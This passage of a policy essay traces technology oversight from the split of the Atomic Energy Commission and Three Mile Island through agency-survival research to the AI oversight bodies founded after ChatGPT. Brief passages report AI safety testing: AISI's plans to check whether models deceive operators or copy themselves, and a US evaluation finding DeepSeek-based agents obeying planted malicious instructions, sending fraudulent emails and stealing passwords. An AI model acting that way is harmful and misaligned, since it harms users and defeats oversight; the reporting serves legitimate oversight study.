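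Congress divided the AEC in October 1974. The NRC took over licensing and inspection the following January, and a separate energy research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over development. No single accident caused the split. Critics had complained about the conflict of interest for years, and after the 1973 oil embargo, politicians also wanted one agency to develop every kind of energy. Even some supporters of nuclear power favoured a separate regulator because the public might trust it more.

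The new commission inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and many of its habits. It passed all five tests fairly well on paper, but a reactor core melted only four years after the commission opened.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure but stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They also thought the system contained too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. The containment building held most of the radioactive material, and people nearby received, on average, less radiation than a chest X-ray gives.

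After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, President Carter appointed a commission of twelve, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have stayed minor if people had handled it properly. The commission criticised the operators' training, the confusing control room, the company's management and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, rather than blaming the operators alone.

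The most damaging finding was that neither the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, nor the NRC had given other plants clear instructions in time after a similar incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In September 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open there, and the operators had also cut back the cooling. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues that the same mistake could uncover the core of a reactor at higher power.

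According to the Kemeny Commission, the NRC had concentrated on licensing new plants and on large, dramatic failures, and paid too little attention to how people ran plants from day to day. Its rules had also become so complicated that companies equated obeying them with being safe. This is an important limit on the five tests, because the NRC could have demanded the Davis-Besse records and ordered changes, but it had no good system for noticing that it should.

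After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued no new operating licences for most of a year. It stationed inspectors permanently at every plant, required better operator training and clearer control rooms, and set up an office to look for patterns in operating problems across the industry. It also made emergency planning a condition of a licence. The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but President Carter kept the five and gave the chairman more authority.

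### Why the industry founded its own inspectorate

Companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, less than nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes their motive in the title of his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). A serious accident at the worst plant could lead the public or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to close all the others, so every company had a strong financial interest in how safely the others ran their plants. This is unusual, because in other industries a company may gain business when a competitor harms its customers, as when a restaurant causes food poisoning.

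Rees describes INPO as depending mainly on embarrassment. It sent a team to each plant for about two weeks, usually every year or two. The team included experienced staff from other companies, who knew what a well-run plant looked like and took ideas back to their own companies. The team watched people work and checked equipment and records. INPO then rated the plant and discussed the results with the company's senior managers.

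At private meetings, INPO showed the chief executives how their plants compared with everyone else's. Executives who might have ignored a technical report did not want to come last in front of the people whose opinion they valued most. The companies also faced financial pressure, because the insurer they jointly owned to cover damage to their plants required INPO membership and considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums.

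The NRC's power to shut plants down backed up INPO's peer pressure. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough improvement. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's pressure was much more effective after that. It pushed the owner's board to change the company's leadership, and the top executives left in 1988.

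INPO had a clear mandate to find risks and a large technical staff. Members let its inspectors in voluntarily, although a company that refused would have trouble with its insurer. INPO could not legally close a plant, and it depended on the industry for funding. It also kept its ratings secret. This made plant staff more willing to admit mistakes, but people living near a badly run plant could not learn what INPO had found.

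The evidence that safety improved is fairly good. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. INPO's share of the credit is harder to determine, because the NRC's new requirements took effect over the same period and plants also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. Rees's account suggests that the two bodies needed each other, because INPO was better at judging how well people ran a plant but only the NRC could force it to stop.

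### Did regulation stop nuclear construction?

The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that regulators made nuclear power too expensive. A large plant cost about $170 million in the early 1970s and an average of $1.7 billion in 1983, while consumer prices a little more than doubled. Cohen blamed "regulatory ratcheting", in which rules kept getting stricter and were almost never loosened. Changes during construction were especially expensive because workers might have to tear out finished pipes and wait for new designs while the company paid interest on a plant that produced no electricity.

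His complaint about changing rules is convincing, and Three Mile Island made the problem worse for half-built plants. But the accident did not cause the collapse in new orders. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and four in 1975, four years before the accident. Electricity demand had started growing more slowly after the oil embargo, and high interest rates hurt any project that took a decade to finish. After the accident, utilities kept building many of the reactors they had started, and the number of licensed reactors rose from about 70 at the time to about 110 in 1990.

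Regulation was therefore one of several causes, and probably a large one for plants completed in the 1980s. As with medicines, some of the harm from caution was hard to see. When a utility burned coal instead of building a reactor, the air pollution killed people without causing a memorable accident.

This argument has recently won support in Washington. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its five commissioners. The NRC can still refuse a licence, but it is less independent than it was, and its new mission moves it a little closer to the dual mandate that Congress ended in 1974.

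## Why did some shocks leave lasting oversight and others not?

Most of the bodies that came out of these shocks lasted more than ten years, but few had the power to stop a technology. That power came from laws, usually ones that extended an authority the government already had over the same people. Why so many of the bodies survived is a separate question, and a harder one to answer.

### The scores

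The table shows how each body scored on the five tests in its early years, and the last column shows whether it still met them ten years later. It also includes three bodies that no single shock produced, for comparison. It omits NASA and ARPA, the main products of Sputnik, because neither had a mandate to find risks.

| Shock | Body | Finds risks | Own staff and budget | Access | Can stop | Independent | Lasting |
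|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 1938 powers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Sputnik, 1957 | President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | FDA, 1962 powers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo 1 fire, 1967 | NASA's outside safety panel | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
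| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Cambridge city committee | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Health and Safety Executive, Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
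| Morris worm, 1988 | Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, 2020–21 | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Yes | Yes | Not yet | No | Yes | Too early |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Cyber Safety Review Board | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| None | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
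| None | Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| None | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these scores are open to argument:

- The FDA gets a yes for stopping drugs in 1938, although it had only a limited time to object.
- PSAC counts as lasting because it was still criticising government programmes in 1967, six years before Nixon abolished it.
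- NASA's safety panel fails on access and independence because NASA's own administrator controlled its visits and its membership. It has been more independent since 2003.
- The RAC gets "partly" for stopping because its main sanction reached only grant-holders.
- Cambridge's scores are for the rules its council restored in 1981, and the yes for lasting forgives the gap before that.
- Britain's Health and Safety Executive passes on access and stopping because its inspectors can enter workplaces and prohibit dangerous work.
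- INPO gets "partly" for access because a company could legally refuse its inspectors, but at a cost. It was independent of any one company but not of the industry.
- CERT gets "partly" for its budget and its independence because both depended on DARPA, which had built the network.
- CISA's access to companies depends on its unfinished reporting rule, and it can give orders only to federal agencies.
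- The Cyber Safety Review Board relied on CISA for support, and some of its members worked for companies in the industry.
- The NTSB's scores start in 1975, when it left the Department of Transportation.
- The OTA had to describe the benefits of technologies as well as their risks, and only its board of lawmakers, not its staff, could demand documents.
- The NRC's yes for independence describes the commission that opened in 1975, and it would be harder to defend after the changes of 2024 and 2025.

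### The shock, the victims and the plan

The kind of shock only partly explains why some oversight lasted. Accidents gave the FDA its powers, and a rival's success led to one of the weakest bodies in the table. But the Morris worm was also largely an accident, and it produced a team with no power to give orders. The recombinant DNA warning led to stronger oversight than that before anyone had fallen ill. The table also includes only one rival's success, so nobody can separate the effect of fearing the Soviet Union from the effect of the government being almost the only buyer of rockets. The attacks of 2020 and 2021 were deliberate, so they fit none of the three kinds of shock.

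For medicines, it clearly mattered that the public could picture the victims. But after the Apollo 1 fire killed three well-known astronauts, Congress responded with a panel that could only advise. One likely reason is that the astronauts had accepted a dangerous job, while the parents who gave their children the elixir did not know they were taking a risk. The case for government inspection is stronger when customers cannot judge a product than when experts volunteer to test it.

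A bill already before Congress helped the FDA in both 1937 and 1962. CERT and the RAC appeared quickly without one, so having a bill ready seems to matter mainly when a body needs new legal powers. What is proposed matters too, since the plans waiting in 1957 were for research and education, not oversight.

### The industry and the existing agency

INPO is the clearest example of companies inspecting one another because a failure at one could close them all. Biogen similarly wanted rules in Cambridge because it feared an angry public more than inspections. But makers of patent medicines fought the drug bill for years, and the FDA still ended up with far more power than INPO ever had. In the nuclear industry, a shared interest in safety was not enough by itself. The companies had that interest before 1979, yet the warning from Davis-Besse did not reach other plants clearly enough to prevent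 Three Mile Island. After the accident, they agreed to inspections but did not give INPO the power to close a plant.

Some oversight bodies gained the power to stop an activity, and the explanation that best fits is that they had an existing agency to build on. The FDA, the NRC, Britain's workplace inspectorate and the Cambridge committee all built on existing staff or powers. In each case lawmakers could extend a familiar kind of authority to a new subject, which is easier to persuade them to do than inventing a new kind.

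CISA counts against this explanation. It was already an established agency by the time of SolarWinds, but Congress gave it only the right to receive reports from victims of attacks, with no authority over the companies that sell software. An existing agency can also have a conflict of interest. NIH could act quickly on recombinant DNA because it funded the research, but that funding role also made it a poor choice to police the work.

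### Does a statute keep a body alive?

All four bodies with full power to stop something got that power from a law, which in Cambridge's case was a city ordinance. Governments usually need legal authority to forbid a private company to do something. Whether a statute also helps a body survive is a separate question, which researchers have studied in hundreds of other agencies. The RAC lasted 44 years without a founding statute, and CERT has lasted 38 so far.

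The political scientist Herbert Kaufman published the classic count of agency closures in 1976. He compared the agencies inside federal departments in 1923 with those in 1973 and found that only about 15 percent of the 1923 group had gone. His whole list had 421 agencies, of which 27 had ended. Lewis (2002) points out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that comparing only these two years missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, such as one that lasted from 1933 to 1943. This made government look more permanent than it was.

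Lewis used the government's official manual to list agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies and research institutions. Of the 426 agencies, 251 (59 percent) had ended by the end of 1997. The original article misprints the share as 62 percent, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the correct figure. Agencies founded by statute were about half as likely to end as those founded by executive action. An agency's risk of ending rose by about two-thirds when the sitting president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created.

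*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) estimates how much certain features help an agency last. A statute multiplied an agency's typical lifetime by about 1.6 (e^0.49, from a model of the logarithm of lifetime). Limits on how many of an agency's leaders could come from one party roughly tripled its lifetime, and exemption from the White House's normal budget review roughly quadrupled it. Regulators had an estimated 48 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 25 percent for other agencies.

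Lewis's explanation is that ending an agency usually takes Congress, and an agency that the president cannot easily steer stays closer to what Congress wants. The NTSB, now 59 years old, fits this explanation well. Besides the protections for its budget and its members' terms, the law limits how many members can come from one party.

Agencies founded hurriedly during a crisis may behave differently. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, tested Lewis's ideas on the 63 federal organisations founded under President Roosevelt between 1933 and 1936 in response to the Depression. More than half were gone within 12 years, and only 16 remained in 2007. Those created by law had lasted 37 years on average and the others 23, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other features. The effects of some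 features reversed as organisations aged. A board, for example, raised the risk of closure for about the first six and a half years and lowered it afterwards.

These results weaken the case for statutes but do not refute it. The estimate is based on only 63 organisations and is so imprecise that it does not quite rule out the effect Lewis found. Still, it suggests that statutes protect crisis agencies less reliably than Lewis's larger sample implies.

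*Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed 12 studies and concluded that the bodies least likely to be abolished are regulators that were created by law and are at least 12 years old. The most likely are young advisory bodies created by executive order. The Cyber Safety Review Board was one of these, and it lost all its members within three years. But the President's Science Advisory Committee and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee were also advisory bodies without a founding statute, and both lasted more than ten years.

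The studies disagree partly because they define the end of an agency differently. The share of agencies that ended each year ranged from 0.4 percent in one study to 3.1 percent in another. Libgober (2020) regards these definitions as the main difficulty in the debate. If an agency's former staff do the same work for a new legal body, it is unclear whether the agency has ended.

This is an even bigger problem for studying oversight. A strict count would record the end of the Atomic Energy Commission as a death, although splitting it up made nuclear regulation more independent. It would also record CISA as surviving, even though the agency lost almost a third of its staff.

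### When agencies are most at risk

Politicians seldom hear about an agency unless it has failed. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) builds a mathematical model on this premise. In the model, a politician who has just created an agency does not know whether it is competent or faithful to its purpose, and each failure is evidence that it isn't. Because closing the agency is expensive and hard to undo, the politician does better to wait for enough evidence. The model therefore predicts that the risk of closure starts low, rises as failures accumulate, and falls again among agencies that have avoided them.

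Carpenter and Lewis found this pattern in data on 395 agencies. They give the year when closure is most likely as the fifth in their abstract but the twelfth in their conclusion, so a ten-year-old body may be past the most dangerous period or about to enter it. They also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the government had a large deficit, which fits their view that closing an agency costs money in the short run.

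The regulators in the table did not suffer much from their failures, although the model is discouraging for inspectorates, whose successes are mostly accidents that never happen. The NRC survived Three Mile Island, and the FDA gained power from the elixir deaths. When people blame a disaster on weak law rather than on a bad agency, the agency can gain power.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

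The end of the OTA, a congressional agency that studied the effects of new technologies, shows how little a statute can protect an oversight body. No accident or foreign success led to the agency's creation. Debate about it began in the late 1960s, according to the OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. President Nixon signed the founding act in October 1972, a few months before he abolished PSAC. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) says the agency was meant to give Congress early indications of the probable benefits and harms of technologies. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment to Keep up with Science* notes that 12 lawmakers from both parties governed it.

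The OTA lasted 23 years, although its design should have protected it longer. Congress created it by statute as its own agency, so the White House did not review its budget. Lewis estimates that agencies outside this review had close to a 60 percent chance of lasting 50 years.

Republicans took control of Congress in 1995 after promising to cut government. Some argued that the Congressional Research Service could take over much of the OTA's work. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many also resented the office for moving into subjects outside its original job, such as health care, which Democrats had tolerated. On 27 July, House and Senate negotiators agreed on a spending bill for Congress with no money for the OTA. The office's director, Roger Herdman, told The Scientist that Congress had founded the OTA to avoid relying on advice that reflected the agendas of the executive branch or private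 organisations (*Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*).

Congress defunded the OTA but did not repeal its founding act. The act was still in the U.S. Code in January 1996, and Graves and Schuman (2019) noted in *Fact Sheet* that the office still existed in law 24 years after losing its funding. The statute could protect the OTA from a president, but Congress could still close the office by not funding it.

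Presidents have also tried to empty agencies without repealing the laws that created them. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk, put almost all the staff of AmeriCorps, the federal community service agency, on leave and ordered an end to almost half of its grants, according to Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE's Final Failure*.

Supporters outside government may matter more than legal status. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate* (2012) compares the OTA with three other agencies that Congress tried to close. Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Interstate Commerce Commission, but the National Endowment for the Arts survived. According to the article, an active network of supporters helps an agency resist closure. The OTA's main client was Congress, so it had few other supporters to turn to when Congress lost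 interest.

The two regulators that closed had much more legal power than the OTA, so legal power was not enough to keep an agency open. But when Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created a new board to do the remaining work. Congress could close the OTA without deciding who would do its job, because nobody had to wait for an OTA report before selling a product or running a railway.

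Congress eventually revived some of that job by directing the Government Accountability Office, its auditor, to assess technologies from fiscal 2002. The Congressional Research Service counts 16 assessments, fewer than one a year, between then and 2019, when the auditor set up a new office for science and technology.

### What was already planned

The shocks differ in how much they added to existing plans. They most clearly caused the creation of CERT and the RAC, since there is no sign of a plan for either before the alarm. INPO probably belongs with them, because the nuclear companies founded nothing like it until an accident threatened them all.

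Bills to regulate medicines already existed when the shocks came, and the shocks changed the powers those bills would grant. The timing was partly luck, because if the elixir had appeared in 1931, Congress would have had no bill to add a review clause to.

The advisory committee and the education plan both predated Sputnik, so the satellite mostly changed their timing, budgets and rank. The NTSB and the NRC were created through wider reorganisations, without a single dramatic event to prompt them. Three Mile Island later changed how the NRC worked, but not its basic power to refuse a licence.

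### What so few cases can show

Other researchers have had the same difficulty with famous cases. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies of how rich democracies responded to crises in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. Its introduction starts from the 2008 financial panic, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion, which killed 11 workers, and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. The responses ranged from cosmetic changes that hid inaction to stricter standards and reorganised agencies. The book recommends permanent expert agencies to investigate crises, roughly as the NTSB does for transport.

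The book's concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, acknowledges that the book studied crises that were typically followed by some regulatory change, so it could examine how governments respond but not how often. The chapter suggests that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, for example, may have led to no significant regulatory change. Some regulation also arrives without a crisis, such as the American programme against acid rain in 1990.

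The table in this section has the same bias, probably to a greater degree. Thirteen of its rows are old enough to judge or have already failed, and 12 of those count as lasting. New Deal organisations had only a slightly better than even chance of surviving ten years. If the chance were exactly even, the probability of at least 12 out of 13 lasting would be less than 1 in 500. The more likely explanation is that short-lived bodies were forgotten, though the ones in the table might be unusually durable. Several rows also describe new duties for existing agencies, and the FDA appears twice.

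The table's 14 rows, nearly all of them American, are too few to weigh the six explanations against one another. If each explanation is simply present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations. The bodies that could stop something had both a law and an existing authority behind them, so these cases cannot show which mattered more.

A single case can still refute a claim that something always or never happens. CERT lasted without a statute and the OTA did not survive despite having one, so a statute is neither necessary nor sufficient for a body to last. Estimating how much a statute or a customer's death raises the odds of lasting oversight would require a different study, starting with a list of alarms taken from newspapers of the time and chosen before anyone checked which ones had led to an inspectorate.

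## What did governments build after ChatGPT, up to the end of 2025?

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could answer questions and write essays or computer code. Over the next three years, governments founded three main bodies to examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These were Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a testing unit in the US Commerce Department (the US AI centre), and the European Commission's AI Office. At the end of 2025, none of them could make a company hand over a model or stop its release. European law was due to give the AI Office both powers in August 2026.

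Governments created these bodies in response to the alarm that followed ChatGPT. A second shock came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. Many people called it a "Sputnik moment" and used it to argue for speed over caution. But the US government had begun to undo its AI rules before R1 caused alarm in Washington.

### The warnings of 2023

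In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The alarm of 2023 was closest to a scientists' warning, because the disasters the signatories feared had not happened. But unlike the biologists of 1974, who asked for a pause in their own experiments, the leading laboratories kept training larger models and left governments to manage the risk. Few governments employed anyone who could test a frontier model.

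### AISI

Britain acted first, announcing the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. That November, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) during an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". She meant that people had been surprised by their own invention rather than by a rival, and she gave AISI the mission of reducing such surprises.

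AISI planned to test whether a model could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, whether it might harm society through bias or manipulation, whether its safeguards would withstand an attack, and whether it might escape human control, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself. AISI also provided the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

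The government created AISI without passing a law. It could therefore set AISI up quickly, as DARPA had done with CERT, but a later government could also close it without asking Parliament. Under its founding paper, AISI would not act as a regulator, take responsibility for decisions to release a model, or certify any system as safe.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) did much better on staff. Its *Fourth progress report* lists more than 30 technical researchers by the spring of 2024, a new office in San Francisco, and Inspect, a testing platform that anyone could use. The government promised AISI annual funding for the rest of the decade if it could show it still needed the money.

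Britain also gave AISI priority access to computers it was building for AI research in general, including Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Funding for AI development thus also supported oversight, much as American rockets carried the Vela satellites. The computers helped with oversight because AISI had a duty to test models and could use them to do so.

AISI was also more independent than the taskforce it replaced. The taskforce was supposed to find new uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's AI capabilities, as well as study risks. When the government founded AISI, it moved the first two jobs to other parts of the same department, so one minister was still responsible for both promoting AI and testing it.

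### The American order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit began. The order required the Commerce Department to make companies report plans to train very large models, how they protected those models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies also had to report large clusters of AI computers.

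Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. This let him impose the duty without Congress, and a later president could end it the same way. The duty required companies to report the results of their own tests, but it did not let officials run tests themselves.

That became the job of the US AI centre, which opened as the US AI Safety Institute. The order had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, to write guidelines for testing AI, and the department put the new institute at NIST. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, promised in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the two countries' institutes would work "in lockstep".

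NIST was a sensible place to put the new institute because it already had technical staff and had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. But unlike the agencies that the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grew out of, NIST had no authority over companies, so the institute had none to extend.

### Testing by consent

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release, and would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The agreements were not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

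Under such an arrangement, a company that is nearly ready to release a model gives government researchers access to it. The researchers try to get dangerous help from the model or break its safeguards, then tell the company what they found. The company decides whether to fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead anyway. AISI also relied on companies' consent. In its founding paper, the government noted that companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access, and said it would "seek" the same for AISI.

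Companies had good reasons to agree to testing. Some tests for national security risks require secret knowledge about weapons that only governments have, so a company gets expertise it could not hire. A company may also speak more freely to a tester that cannot punish it, as plant staff did with INPO's inspectors. The OECD lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers whose models AISI has tested, so the voluntary system reached most of the leading Western companies.

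The weakness of testing by agreement is that the company controls the conditions. It can offer access too late for thorough testing, or withdraw it after an embarrassing result. A developer that never signs an agreement may be the one that most needs testing. INPO could rely on an insurer and, ultimately, on a regulator that could close a plant, but AISI and the US AI centre had no similar backing.

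### What European law adds

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, so legislators were already considering a bill when ChatGPT appeared. The original draft mainly regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, and was poorly suited to a chatbot with thousands of uses. Legislators had started to discuss general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, but the chatbot's success made the question urgent, and they added rules for the models themselves. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the act came into force in August 2024. Congress had added the review of new drugs to a pending bill in much the same way.

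The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) set up the AI Office as an enforcer before the act became law. The office was therefore created by executive decision, though its powers come from legislation.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that build on one another. The office can first demand documents about how a company trained and tested a model. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then order the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be over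 €9 billion.

The power to evaluate models is the clearest difference between the European arrangement and the British and American ones. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, officials can request access to a model through the kind of connection software developers use, or by other technical means, and can ask for its source code. They must state their reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. They can use this power when a company's documents do not settle whether it is obeying the law, or to investigate a model that may pose a serious risk across Europe, for instance after a warning from a panel of scientists. The power also applies to companies that decline to sign a voluntary agreement.

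This is still weaker than approval before sale, because an AI company can release a model in Europe without the AI Office's permission, and the office must then find a reason to act. The office also could not use its enforcement powers until August 2026, a year after companies' duties under the rules for general-purpose models began. In the meantime, it relied on a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed and Meta did not.

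The AI Office has a dual mandate, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. Under the 2024 decision, it must both enforce the AI rules and support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI. It sits in the European Commission's department for digital policy, and its operating money comes from the AI part of a programme for spreading digital technology.

Staffing was another problem. The European Commission counted more than 125 staff in the office, but these included lawyers, economists and assistants, and only one of its six units was devoted to AI safety. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that two rounds of recruitment in 2024 brought in 27 technology specialists, although the safety unit did attract some well-regarded researchers. In November 2025 the office planned to hire 53 more people, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI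 Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. Some of them would handle extra duties that the Commission wanted to centralise there, so the new posts would not all relieve the existing staff. (By 2026, just over 40 of more than 140 staff worked in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.)

The table scores the three bodies at the end of 2024, before DeepSeek's R1. All three are too young to count as lasting.

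| Body | Legal basis | Finds risks | Own staff and budget | Access | Can stop | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Government decision | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| US AI centre | Executive action | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act | Yes | Partly | Not yet | Not yet | No |

The US AI centre gets "partly" for staff and budget because no law guaranteed them either. It also gets "partly" for independence because it belonged to a department that promotes American business, although NIST, the agency that housed it, mostly works on measurement.

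Governments also agreed in May 2024 to link their AI safety institutes in an international network, which first met that November in San Francisco. The network helps its members develop common testing methods but has no inspectors or legal powers of its own. The closest historical parallel is the association of computer emergency teams founded after the Morris worm. That association also grew quickly because joining required no new law.

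### The second "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It performed close to the best American models, cost much less to use, and was free to download. On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post that Fortune (2025) reproduced. The next day, American shares lost more than $1 trillion, and President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, according to *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025).

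In 1957 people who invoked Sputnik mostly wanted the government to spend more, whereas investors in 2025 mostly wanted it to regulate less. Alex Rampell, a partner at Andreessen's firm, described the original response to Sputnik as an "expensive crash program" but did not ask for another. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, Rampell (2025) asked for light regulation and for American companies to be free to publish their models as DeepSeek had. He conceded that the comparison with Sputnik was imprecise.

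The difference makes sense because the government had been paying for nearly all American rockets, whereas private companies were already paying for AI. Several of them had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, days before the market fell. Andreessen and Rampell also had money at stake, since their firm invests in AI companies. Rampell's complaint that Biden's order constrained computing power is misleading, because the order required companies to report models above a threshold but did not stop them from training any.

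DeepSeek cannot have caused the main change in American policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* dates the revocation of Biden's order to 20 January, Trump's first day back in office. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. On 23 January Trump signed a replacement, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made "global AI dominance" the official aim. It told officials to review all agency actions taken under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that obstructed that aim.

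The market panic came four days later and gave the administration a better argument for a decision it had already made. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that DeepSeek had proved Trump right, because Biden's rules had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. But Meyer points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies.

The replacement order also required an action plan within 180 days, so the plan the White House published in July 2025 was not originally a response to DeepSeek either, though DeepSeek may have influenced its contents. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for less regulation, more support for models that anyone can download, and stricter controls on AI chip exports. It also gives the US AI centre a surprising amount to do: test frontier models for national security risks in partnership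 with their developers, recruit leading researchers, and work with DARPA to understand and control AI systems. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) singles out the section on testing for praise.

The plan also told the centre to evaluate Chinese models. In September 2025 the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In simulations, AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work, and some sent fraudulent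 emails or stole passwords.

These findings are useful, and the centre could produce them without DeepSeek's permission because the models were public. A rival's success had given an oversight body more work. But the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as evidence that "American AI dominates". An inspectorate that tests foreign products partly to show that domestic ones are better has a bad incentive to test the domestic ones less strictly. The evaluation does not show that the centre did so, since it was assigned to compare the two.

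### Retreat, or a remit that could survive?

Britain was the first to rename its institute, changing the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute (still AISI) on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

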